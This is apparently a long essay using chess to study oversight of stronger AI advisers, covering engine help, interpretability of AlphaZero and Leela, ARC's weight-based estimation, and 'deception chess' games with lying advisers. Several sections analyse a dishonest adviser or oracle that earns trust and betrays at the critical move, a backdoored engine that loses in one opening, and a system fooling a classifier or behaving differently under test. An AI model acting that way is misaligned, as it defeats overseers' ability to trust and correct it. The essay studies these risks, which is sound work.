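Keren tested this in the same study to learn how much a cheat could gain from a handful of engine moves, few enough to escape detection. Two copies of Stockfish played each other at 1500 Elo, while a third copy, at its full strength of 3190, occasionally chose a move for White. After each such move, White went back to playing at 1500. Without help, White scored about 0.51, slightly more than half because it moved first.

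Engine moves at random moments helped very little. One move left White's score at 0.51, and five raised it only to 0.585. Presumably, most of the time either the weak player's own move was good enough or the advantage soon disappeared.

Keren then tried two ways of choosing when to intervene. The first is based only on the immediate gain. Before each of White's moves, the helper samples ten moves that the weak player might make and ten of its own, and compares their average evaluations. If its own moves are better by more than a set threshold, it steps in. With one intervention allowed, the best threshold was a gain of 0.205 in expected score, and White's average rose to 0.656. Two interventions gave 0.762 and three gave 0.838. When several interventions remained, using a lower threshold for the first than for the last worked better.

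The second method also accounts for what might be gained by waiting. It estimates how much a strong move now would add to the final result, assuming both sides play weakly afterwards, and the best expected gain from saving the move for later. It intervenes only if acting now looks at least as good, give or take a small margin that Keren tuned. He calls these Bellman policies, after Richard Bellman, whose work on dynamic programming supplied the principle. One intervention chosen this way raised the average score to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. Under the Elo formula, those scores correspond to rating advantages of about 150 and 265 points.

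These averages come from a million games each, so chance hardly affects them. The main doubt is whether they apply to people. Keren subtracts 0.08, the average difference he found between engines and humans in converting advantages, and estimates that a human would score about 0.63 with one well-timed move. The correction is rough, and he has not yet run the experiment with human players.

A weak player can evidently benefit from a move without understanding the plan behind it. But in both methods the helper decides when to step in. A player who had to decide when to ask for help would need to recognise the critical moment, which weaker players are often bad at. An overseer who can examine only a few of a system's decisions has a similar problem, because checking at random may miss the few that matter.

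### When both players have an engine

Correspondence chess lets players use engines for the whole game. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits them in its world championship, and players have plenty of time to consult them. In the *World Championship 29 Final*, which began in 2015, players had 50 days for every 10 moves and up to 45 days' leave a year. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the first 32 finals. The figures for the last two finals in the table come from ICCF's reports.

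| Final | Years | Games drawn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
| 11th | 1981–1987 | 41 of 100 | 41% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 of 136 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 101 of 136 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 121 of 136 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | all games finished by August 2026 (54% of the total) | 100% so far |

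Even these percentages overstate how often one player beat another. In the 32nd final, 13 of the 17 decisive games were losses by the player who came last. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), that player seems to have forfeited most of them in satisfactory positions. Another game was decided by a blunder that was probably a mistake in entering the move. The Spectator counted only one ordinary win, Sergey Osipov's over Thomas Schwetlick, but going by CCLA's totals, there may have been two more.

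Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, attributes all ten decisive games in the 33rd final to the sudden death of a competitor, the former world champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. The other six drew every game, including the one against Dronov, and finished half a point behind. The organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final, so it began with 15. Tani (2026), in the following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, noted with regret that every game finished so far had been a draw.

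### Whether the human still adds anything

For some years, good correspondence players could improve on their engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes two examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling on move 21, which would have kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that castling led to an endgame his opponent could draw by setting up a blockade. He moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame and won on move 77. In the other game, played in 2017 against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, he found a bishop move that at first seemed to lose a piece. An engine confirmed the idea once it had searched far enough.

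Interviewed by Nastasio (2018) in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, the American correspondence champion Wolff Morrow made a broader case for the human. He said that a player could get a fairly good rating by copying the engine's moves but would not reach the top. Morrow, who was still using a computer from 2008, made his engine examine moves it had passed over, played out its suggestions to see where they led, and didn't always choose the move with the highest evaluation. A reader replied that this work had little to do with chess ability, since one of the best engine-assisted players had been rated only 1600 in ordinary chess. If so, the human was contributing patience and organisation more than chess skill.

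Both players expected the human contribution to shrink. Morrow thought players would soon be able to prepare a set of safe openings and never lose. He underestimated the new neural-network engines, which he thought could not catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases. Edwards says those engines changed everything. He sees humans' main hope in slow manoeuvring in positions with a fixed pawn structure, where a plan may extend beyond what an engine can search. He tried this against Osipov in the world final. He needed 37 moves to induce Osipov to advance one pawn, and the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. He tried another plan, but the game was still drawn.

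Players still disagree about how much engines need human guidance. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on Lichess, one anonymous poster insisted that guidance was essential, especially in the opening, because engines couldn't see far enough ahead there. The poster cited a recent loss in an ICCF qualifier as evidence that engines still made mistakes. Another poster checked the game and found that even the weak version of Stockfish that Lichess runs in the browser immediately rejected the losing move as a six-pawn blunder. This suggests that the player lost by overruling the engine.

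The draws can't settle the argument. If an engine can already draw nearly every game, a human who improves its play will still usually draw, as will one who merely copies it. A human who overrules it badly will sometimes lose, so the results reveal harmful interventions much more readily than helpful ones. A fairer test would have an unassisted engine play against human-engine teams. One of the Lichess posters predicted that Stockfish, given three minutes a move, would draw every game in ICCF events, but knew nobody willing to make the effort to try it.

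Correspondence chess organisers have begun looking for ways to produce more decisive results. *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (Bokar, 2025) announced a trial tournament that starts from unbalanced positions, as the Top Chess Engine Championship does. If humans still contribute something, it should show more clearly in positions where a small improvement can turn a draw into a win. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws in many tournaments at about 98% and describes another trial, in which a draw earns more points for the player who finishes with more material. That rule would separate the players, but it would also give them a slightly different goal from their engines'.

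For now, the evidence favours the view that the human adds little at the top level. The best examples of humans improving on an engine's play predate the current engines, and Edwards, who supplied two of them, thinks the time when humans could do this is nearly over.

### When it is reasonable to follow without understanding

A correspondence player who plays an engine's move they can't explain is usually making a sensible choice, largely because they know that developers built the engine to win chess games. The player wants to win this one, and neither fact changes between moves. The player only has to judge whether the engine is good enough, whereas the overseer of a general AI system also has to work out what the system is trying to do. Its developers may have trained it to be helpful and honest, but they have to infer from its behaviour whether they succeeded.

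The engine also has a long record in the same game the player is about to play. Keren could run a million games to measure the effect of a single move. General AI systems have records too, but developers replace them often and users keep giving them new kinds of work, so an overseer may have to rely on results from an older model or from easier tasks. A chess player can also tolerate an occasional loss, but an overseer may not be able to.

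Finally, every chess game ends with a score that people can read without understanding the moves. Some work by general AI systems is nearly as easy to score, since a program can pass or fail a set of tests and a computer can check a formal proof. But advice on a company's strategy or a government's policy may take years to prove wrong, and even then people may disagree about whether the advice was to blame. Often the only person available to score such work is the overseer who couldn't follow it.

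An overseer can partly make up for a short record or poor scoring by collecting more results and designing better tests. Not knowing the system's goal is harder to remedy, because a system with a goal other than the intended one could do well on every scored task to gain people's trust with tasks nobody could score. Similarly, if a chess player's adviser might secretly want them to lose, good advice early in the game would not guarantee good advice at the critical moment.

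## AlphaZero and Leela: how much of the mechanism can be recovered

An overseer who doubts an adviser's goals could try to look inside the adviser. If it is a neural network, anyone who has its weights can inspect them, and someone who understood them well enough could predict its behaviour without asking what it was trying to achieve. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex to predict from their design, and by Vinge's principle a weaker player can't work out all of a stronger player's moves unaided. Neither point proves that a capability gap forces an overseer to rely on goals.

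Research has made some progress towards explaining how chess networks choose moves, but finding a concept inside a network falls far short of predicting its moves. Suppose a researcher finds that some of a network's internal numbers track how exposed the king is. The network might not use those numbers when it chooses a move. If altering them changes the move, the network does use them, but something else may outweigh them in the next position. To predict the move, the researcher has to know how all these influences combine.

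### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess by combining a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the result, with a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many close matches between human chess concepts and the network's internal states. Human concepts may describe the later stages of a network's calculation less well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that concepts such as control of the centre could be read from the early layers of another network, which plays at grandmaster level, with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%.

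Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't have. As a network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector v, which gives each of these numbers a weight. To find one, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line it rejected. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of the rejected line, then v must satisfy

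v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line

The preferred line therefore scores at least as high on the concept at every step. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among the vectors that qualify, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero. Schut and colleagues applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, hoping to find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

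Many of the resulting vectors represented known concepts or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This student chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts that passed, the student learned much more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

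A second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns in its activations. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from the grandmasters' games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. The test compares recorded games, so it could count an idea as new if grandmasters know it but rarely get to play it.

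### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
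|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural bishop move to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn to h6, though it seems to lose time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

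The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given these results and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. At 0.3 the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. The study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less prone to it, and they call the study a proof of concept.

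Because a correct answer was AlphaZero's own move, these scores also measure how well the grandmasters could make step forecasts. After studying, some of the best players in the world predicted AlphaZero's move about half the time, in positions chosen to be hard. They hadn't seen the concept vectors or any description of the concepts. The vectors determined which positions they studied, but the forecasts came from their own chess judgement. This kind of teaching helps people predict a stronger player by making them stronger themselves. A club player would have to improve much more, and even Schut and colleagues had trouble saying exactly what some of the puzzles for one concept had in common.

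### Look-ahead in Leela

The clearest evidence that a chess network uses the information researchers have found in it comes from Leela, the engine that gave odds to grandmasters. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network with search switched off. They wanted to know whether it relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position or also works out what will happen next. The network chooses a move after a single pass through its 15 layers, yet plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

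In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4. They could test this because Leela has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They made a small change to the board, chosen to alter Leela's preferred move while barely affecting a weaker network. Then they used a technique called activation patching: they ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered board.

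In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square of the follow-up move, such as h4, reduced the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the first move's destination and the square where the board had been altered.

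Jenner and colleagues also found that one of the network's attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, often carries information from the follow-up square back to the square of the first move. When they set that head's connection between the two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million such connections, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a probe, a small model, on the network's activations to predict where the follow-up move would go. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

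These figures come from selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. They did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer and alternative lines. Cruz found traces of the player's third and fourth moves in a line, although the probe became less accurate with distance and was weak by the fourth. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it considers both. Cruz also found that the mechanism varies with the position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece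 that has just moved and the follow-up lands on a different square. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has much effect, so studying only the first kind of position would give a poor idea of how Leela handles the second.

### Winning moves that Leela finds and then rejects

Even where look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) effectively made a separate chess player out of each layer by sending the network's activations after that layer directly to the stage that selects a move. In a tournament among these players, the layer 10 player was rated about 1,080 and the full network about 2,270.

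Some of the weaker players solved puzzles that the full network got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, because the winning move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues. Most of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half led to checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two, which a club player can often find.

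Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. Cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found still made the winning move less likely. The network also estimates the chance of winning from a position, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles its estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it selected.

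Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was the cause, since the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. To test this, they altered the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, and failed 129 it had previously solved. The preference for safety is therefore a large part of the cause, though Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the network implements it.

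The training objective doesn't seem to be the problem. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of its own search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the winning move. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games.

An overseer who detected the winning line in Leela's activations would have expected a sacrifice in these positions, but the network would have played something else. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict the network's behaviour. An overseer reasoning from Leela's goals would have made the same mistake, since a strong player who wants to win doesn't pass up a mate in two. A forecast of the game's result would have been more accurate, because in real games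 Leela combines the network with search, and with enough search it finds these moves.

None of this work forecasts a network's next move from the concepts or mechanisms found inside it. The 92% probe comes closest, but it takes the first move from the network's output and predicts the follow-up. Running a copy of the network gives the next move exactly, so a forecast based on understanding would be more useful for situations in which nobody has run the network yet. There is the least evidence for such forecasts in those situations.

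### Estimating the result from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, hopes to forecast outcomes from a network's weights without translating the network into human concepts. People usually measure how often an engine wins by having it play many games. ARC wants an algorithm that takes the weights and a description of the games the engine will face, and estimates its chance of winning by analysing the network's computation.

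The estimate would not show what the engine was trying to do. Suppose someone had secretly trained the engine to lose on purpose in one rare opening. As with the bribed grandmaster, a forecast based on its strength would be badly wrong about games with that opening. A good estimator would give a low chance of winning those games, because whatever makes the engine lose is in its weights. The overseer would learn that something was wrong without anyone deciding whether the engine wanted to lose.

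ARC's estimator would forecast the outcome without assuming a goal. Dennett's method makes separate assumptions about the system's goal and its competence, whereas the estimator would calculate their combined effect on the result. ARC is looking for a shortcut to a calculation that, for Deep Blue, would require unlimited computing power.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the computation and never assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones. The term has no formal definition, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs tested. If the hundred are treated as a representative sample, the estimated average is 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because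 the tests cover only a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the structural estimate of 0 still applies to the rest. Raising it to 1 would require a structural reason why the network always outputs 1.

This approach matters if a system behaves differently when it detects a test, even though it ignores good evidence. It could also make the probability of very rare failures much easier to estimate. In another of ARC's examples, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by running the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ trials. An overseer who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, using about three million trials in total.

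ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as random testing. Averaging 1/ε² random trials of a network M gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. A first version of the principle holds that, for every network, some explanation of reasonable length would let an estimator G achieve

(G − average of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M

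in roughly the time those trials would take. As it stands, the explanation could cheat by simply stating the average. ARC's full version therefore requires the estimator to answer a range of randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the estimator has to use it.

So far, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had its best results on much simpler networks than Leela's. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer, describes an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network, with random weights. The algorithm tracks statistics such as the mean and variance from one layer to the next, and estimates the network's average output more efficiently than testing it on random inputs. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve on such methods,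 says they work for wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes and also uses networks with random weights. ARC has reported progress on trained networks too, but those have two layers and Leela's has 15.

The problem is hard because training gives the weights a structure that the estimator has to take into account. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero. In principle, the rules of the game, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describe it, but getting its weights from that description would mean repeating all of its training. He suggests that a useful explanation might add longer programs that run faster. He admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

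Even the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's structure could be hidden in its weights in the same way, no inspection of the finished network would help. Winer therefore expects ARC's methods to follow the network throughout training and record each new structure as it forms, which an overseer who received only the finished network couldn't do.

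An estimator also needs a definition of the outcome it estimates. In chess, the rules define a win. For a general AI system, ARC imagines a second AI that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, and acknowledges that a smarter system could learn to fool this classifier. Even a perfect estimate of how often the classifier would flag an output would then underestimate how often catastrophes would happen.

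In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that he can give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a set of randomly generated mathematics problems and see that it solves most of them, but he can't derive its success rate from its weights. He thinks an explanation very likely exists, but that finding such explanations is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

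## Deception chess: strong advisers whose goals are unknown

Nobody can yet read an adviser's goals from its weights, so an overseer who doubts those goals has to judge the advice without knowing them. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2021), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed using chess to test how well an overseer can do this. They called the adviser an oracle, the usual AI safety term for a system that can affect the world only by sending messages.

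In this proposal, the oracle plays much better than both the player it advises and the opponent. A random draw before the game decides whether the oracle's goal is for the player to win (a friendly oracle) or lose (an anti-aligned one). The player knows the odds of the draw but not its outcome.

Miller and colleagues suggested training the oracles, the player and the opponent by self-play, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero. Without an oracle, the player and the opponent would be equally strong, so the results would show how much the advice helped or hurt. The player would choose a move, hear the oracle's suggestion, and then keep the first choice or switch. The main finding would be the minimum probability that the oracle is friendly for listening to it to help. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for AI safety than one of 20%. People could take the player's place once the oracles were trained.

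### Why the adviser's skill no longer settles the forecast

A player who knows that an engine wants them to win can forecast the result of following it from its strength. This stops working when the goal is in doubt. Suppose a player would score 0.5 alone, 0.99 by following a friendly oracle and 0.01 by following an anti-aligned one. If the two are equally likely, following every suggestion gives an expected score of

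0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

With weaker oracles, which could move the score only to 0.7 or 0.3, the expected score is still 0.5. A stronger oracle makes the result more extreme, but its strength doesn't help the player predict whether the score will be high or low.

Surprising moves are also harder to interpret when the oracle's goals are unknown. It might recommend a baffling sacrifice because the move leads to a win, as Deep Blue would, or because it leads to a loss for a reason the player can't see.

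A friendly oracle has a reason to hold back its best moves, because they can look bizarre to people and a player on guard against deception may reject them. Suppose the best move would add 0.20 to the player's expected score, but the player would accept it only 30% of the time. Recommending it adds 0.06 on average. Recommending a plainer move that would add 0.10, and that the player would accept 90% of the time, adds 0.09. Miller and colleagues expect that a friendly oracle may have to choose moves that are strong and also look strong to the player. The player then loses some of the benefit of the oracle's skill.

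The anti-aligned oracle needs moves that look sound but fail several moves later, though it can also leave out the best move. Chris Land, a FIDE Master (the title below International Master), points out that players often miss a strong move because they never consider it. A deceiver could recommend a weak move over even weaker ones and never mention the strong one. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a theoretical analysis of delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown, includes a similar case in which a hostile AI does best by reporting that useful information is worthless.

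### When following the advice pays

Let p be the probability that the adviser is honest. If the player follows a suggestion, good advice adds g to their expected score and bad advice subtracts l. Following is better than ignoring the adviser only if

p × g > (1 − p) × l

or, rearranged, if p is greater than l / (g + l).

In Keren's simulations, one well-timed engine move added about 0.15 to a weak player's score, which is a realistic gain in a level position. A bad blunder might lower the score by 0.40, in which case the player should follow the suggestion only if the adviser is at least 73% likely to be honest. The threshold depends heavily on how the game is going, as these illustrative figures show.

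| Position | Expected score without advice | Gain g | Loss l | Honesty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly lost | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 25% |
| Level | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 73% |
| Nearly won | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 95% |

A player in a nearly lost position should often follow an adviser who is probably lying, because bad advice can do little further harm. Miller and colleagues regarded this as a nuisance for their experiment, because researchers can learn nothing about how to handle an oracle from players who trust blindly when their position is hopeless.

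If the adviser is strong enough to guarantee a win or a loss, a player with expected score s gains 1 − s by following a friendly adviser and loses s by following a hostile one. Following the advice therefore helps only if p, the probability that the adviser is friendly, is greater than s. A 2020 draft of the proposal by Miller and colleagues contains a special case in which a prize lies behind one of N doors and the oracle knows which. A player who guesses has a 1/N chance of finding the prize, so the oracle is worth following whenever the probability that it is friendly is greater than 1/N.

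So far the player has followed every suggestion. Suppose instead that the player in the level position can judge moves well enough to accept 80% of good suggestions and only 25% of bad ones. The average gain from an honest adviser falls to 0.12, but the average loss from a dishonest one falls to 0.10, and the threshold drops from 73% to 45%. A wider capability gap reduces this benefit by making the player worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

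### An adviser that gives good advice until it matters

The player could try to estimate p from the adviser's record. Suppose the player starts out 50% sure that the adviser is honest and assumes that a dishonest adviser gives bad advice half the time. After ten good suggestions in a row, the player should be 99.9% sure that the adviser is honest, since a dishonest one would give ten in a row only once in 1,024 times.

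But a dishonest adviser might give good advice on every move except the critical one. Ten good suggestions are then equally likely from either adviser, so the player should still estimate a 50% chance that the adviser is honest. The player follows the advice on the critical move expecting to gain 0.15, but loses 0.125 on average.

Miller and colleagues use two games with doors to show when an oracle's good record is a reason to trust it. In the first, the player opens two of many doors in turn, and the oracle suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly oracle suggests the great prize first, which an anti-aligned oracle would never do, because the trust it gained could not make up for giving the prize away. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second suggestion. Game theorists call this a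 separating equilibrium because the two types of oracle behave differently, so the player can tell them apart.

In the second game, one door hides a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second, and the trap does much more harm than the great prize does good. Say the prizes are worth 10 and 1 and the trap is worth -100. The anti-aligned oracle will now direct the player to the great prize first, so that the player trusts its suggestion for the second door. It will copy anything a friendly oracle does to earn trust, so a player who started out 50% sure that the oracle was friendly is still only 50% sure after finding the great prize. By the break-even rule, they would need to be about 99% sure before accepting the second suggestion, because they could gain 1 or lose 100.

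Chess lies somewhere between the two games. A single blunder can undo thirty good moves, which favours the dishonest adviser. But good advice also improves the player's position, and too much of it may let the player win without further help.

### Two games with human advisers

In 2023, a dishonest adviser ran into this problem in a chess game played by members of LessWrong. Yudkowsky had suggested giving a chess player three expert advisers, two of them liars, to see whether the player would improve. He wanted to know whether people could get useful alignment research from AI systems they couldn't trust. Zane, a LessWrong member, recruited volunteers and organised two games. The opponent was supposed to be stronger than the player and weaker than the advisers. Zane didn't want the advisers to use engines, since they were meant to explain their own reasoning.

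| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation (USCF) scale | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Up to about 1500–1600 USCF | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, perhaps 1200–1300 USCF | Komodo 10, officially 1400 on Chess.com but probably weaker |
| Time limit | 3 hours in total, about 2.5 used | 3 hours in total, just over 2 used |
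| Result | Win | Loss |

Zane was the honest adviser in the first game and described it in *Deception Chess*. On move 17, a dishonest adviser named Adam suggested a pawn advance that became Alex's first big mistake. Zane didn't foresee Black's reply and argued little against the move.

On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, wanted to put the queen on d5. One of the two liars, aphyer, also thought this was the best move, and so invented a worry that Black might trap the queen there. Alex believed aphyer and moved the queen to d3. An engine later showed that the danger was real and that d3 was the best move, so aphyer had accidentally saved Alex from a blunder.

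Nine moves later, Zane recommended a pawn sacrifice to reach a simpler endgame that Zane thought was winning. Everyone found this suspicious, and Alex played something else. Alex still won, because Komodo had begun to give material away. Zane wondered afterwards whether it would have been better to avoid suggesting such suspicious-looking moves. This is the friendly oracle's dilemma that Miller and colleagues had described.

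Alex was 70% confident that aphyer was the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex later, but the game was lost before then. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough. Alex had tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers. He gave extra weight to moves that all three suggested, which was sensible because one of the three had to be honest. He felt that he was playing better than usual and that judging a suggested move was much easier than finding one.

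In the second game, Conor was the honest adviser, and Blake and Henri were the liars. Max misunderstood chess notation and played at least one move that none of them had suggested. On move 17, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed the liars instead. Max made the decisive mistake on move 22. Blake told him to capture a rook, while Conor insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max, who was short of time, took the rook at once, and White captured his queen. Checkmate followed on move 34.

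Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars but, once told, he correctly named Henri with 90% confidence. Knowing who is lying helps only if the player knows it before the critical move. Max lost even though he could identify both liars by the end, while the player who won had trusted the wrong adviser.

Zane noticed that the advisers in the second game could hardly discuss more than a move or two ahead, because Max couldn't follow it. They had to argue from general strategic ideas, which made it harder for Conor to justify his suggestions. Principles such as "exchange pieces when you are ahead" have exceptions in many positions, and a liar can nearly always find a principle that supports a bad move. Only concrete analysis shows which principle applies, and Max couldn't check that analysis.

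### How little the games show

Two games, one won and one lost, are too few to estimate how often players would win. That split would occur 32% of the time whether players won 20% or 80% of such games. The games also differed in the player, the advisers and the opponent, so the wider gap may not explain the different result. Aphyer thought that poor lying made the first game a weak guide to what a superhuman AI could do.

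There was also nothing to compare the results with. Alex was perhaps 400 points weaker than Komodo, which by the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 0.09 per game on his own, so the advice probably helped him. Max would very likely have lost without any advisers, so although his loss shows that the honest adviser couldn't rescue him, it doesn't show that the liars made things worse.

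Zane considered the confusion over notation and the short time limit flaws in the second game. One reader replied that they were part of what the experiment should measure, because people who rely on AI advice about alignment will also be confused, short of time and prone to elementary errors, and good advisers ought to anticipate this. If an honest adviser can't get the player to stop for a notation lesson because the player fears a trick, that is worth knowing. Another reader objected that a beginner who keeps misreading notation would lose even with three honest advisers, so the loss is weak evidence about deception.

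Both are right, but about different questions. The second game gives some evidence about whether a beginner can make good use of a mixed group of advisers. To find out how much of the trouble came from lying, someone would have to repeat the game with three honest advisers and the same confused player.

A more serious difficulty is that chess advisers can settle an argument by playing the line out. Zane wanted to forbid test games, because nobody can try out a plan for advanced AI on a copy of the world first. But a reader pointed out that no clear boundary separates playing a test game from saying "if he takes the knight, you move the queen here and win". With enough time, even a beginner could watch the advisers play out every disputed move.

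Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried single positions instead, so that players couldn't judge advisers by how their earlier suggestions had turned out. He wrote the arguments for two imaginary AI advisers himself. One reader, rated about 1450 on Chess.com, initially favoured the honest adviser's move in the first position. The honest adviser then defended it with a line too long for the reader to check, which made the reader suspicious enough to choose the other move. (The two moves were close in strength, and a reader rated 2100 also preferred the wrong one.)

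In the second position, the same reader could question both advisers and did so at length, even bluffing that he would ignore them. He ended up 75% confident in the deceptive one. Its move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. Willis thought asking the honest adviser about the key line would have exposed the disagreement, but he admitted the reader might still have believed the wrong side. The reader said he couldn't see why the line was bad even six moves into it.

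### A test that could settle it

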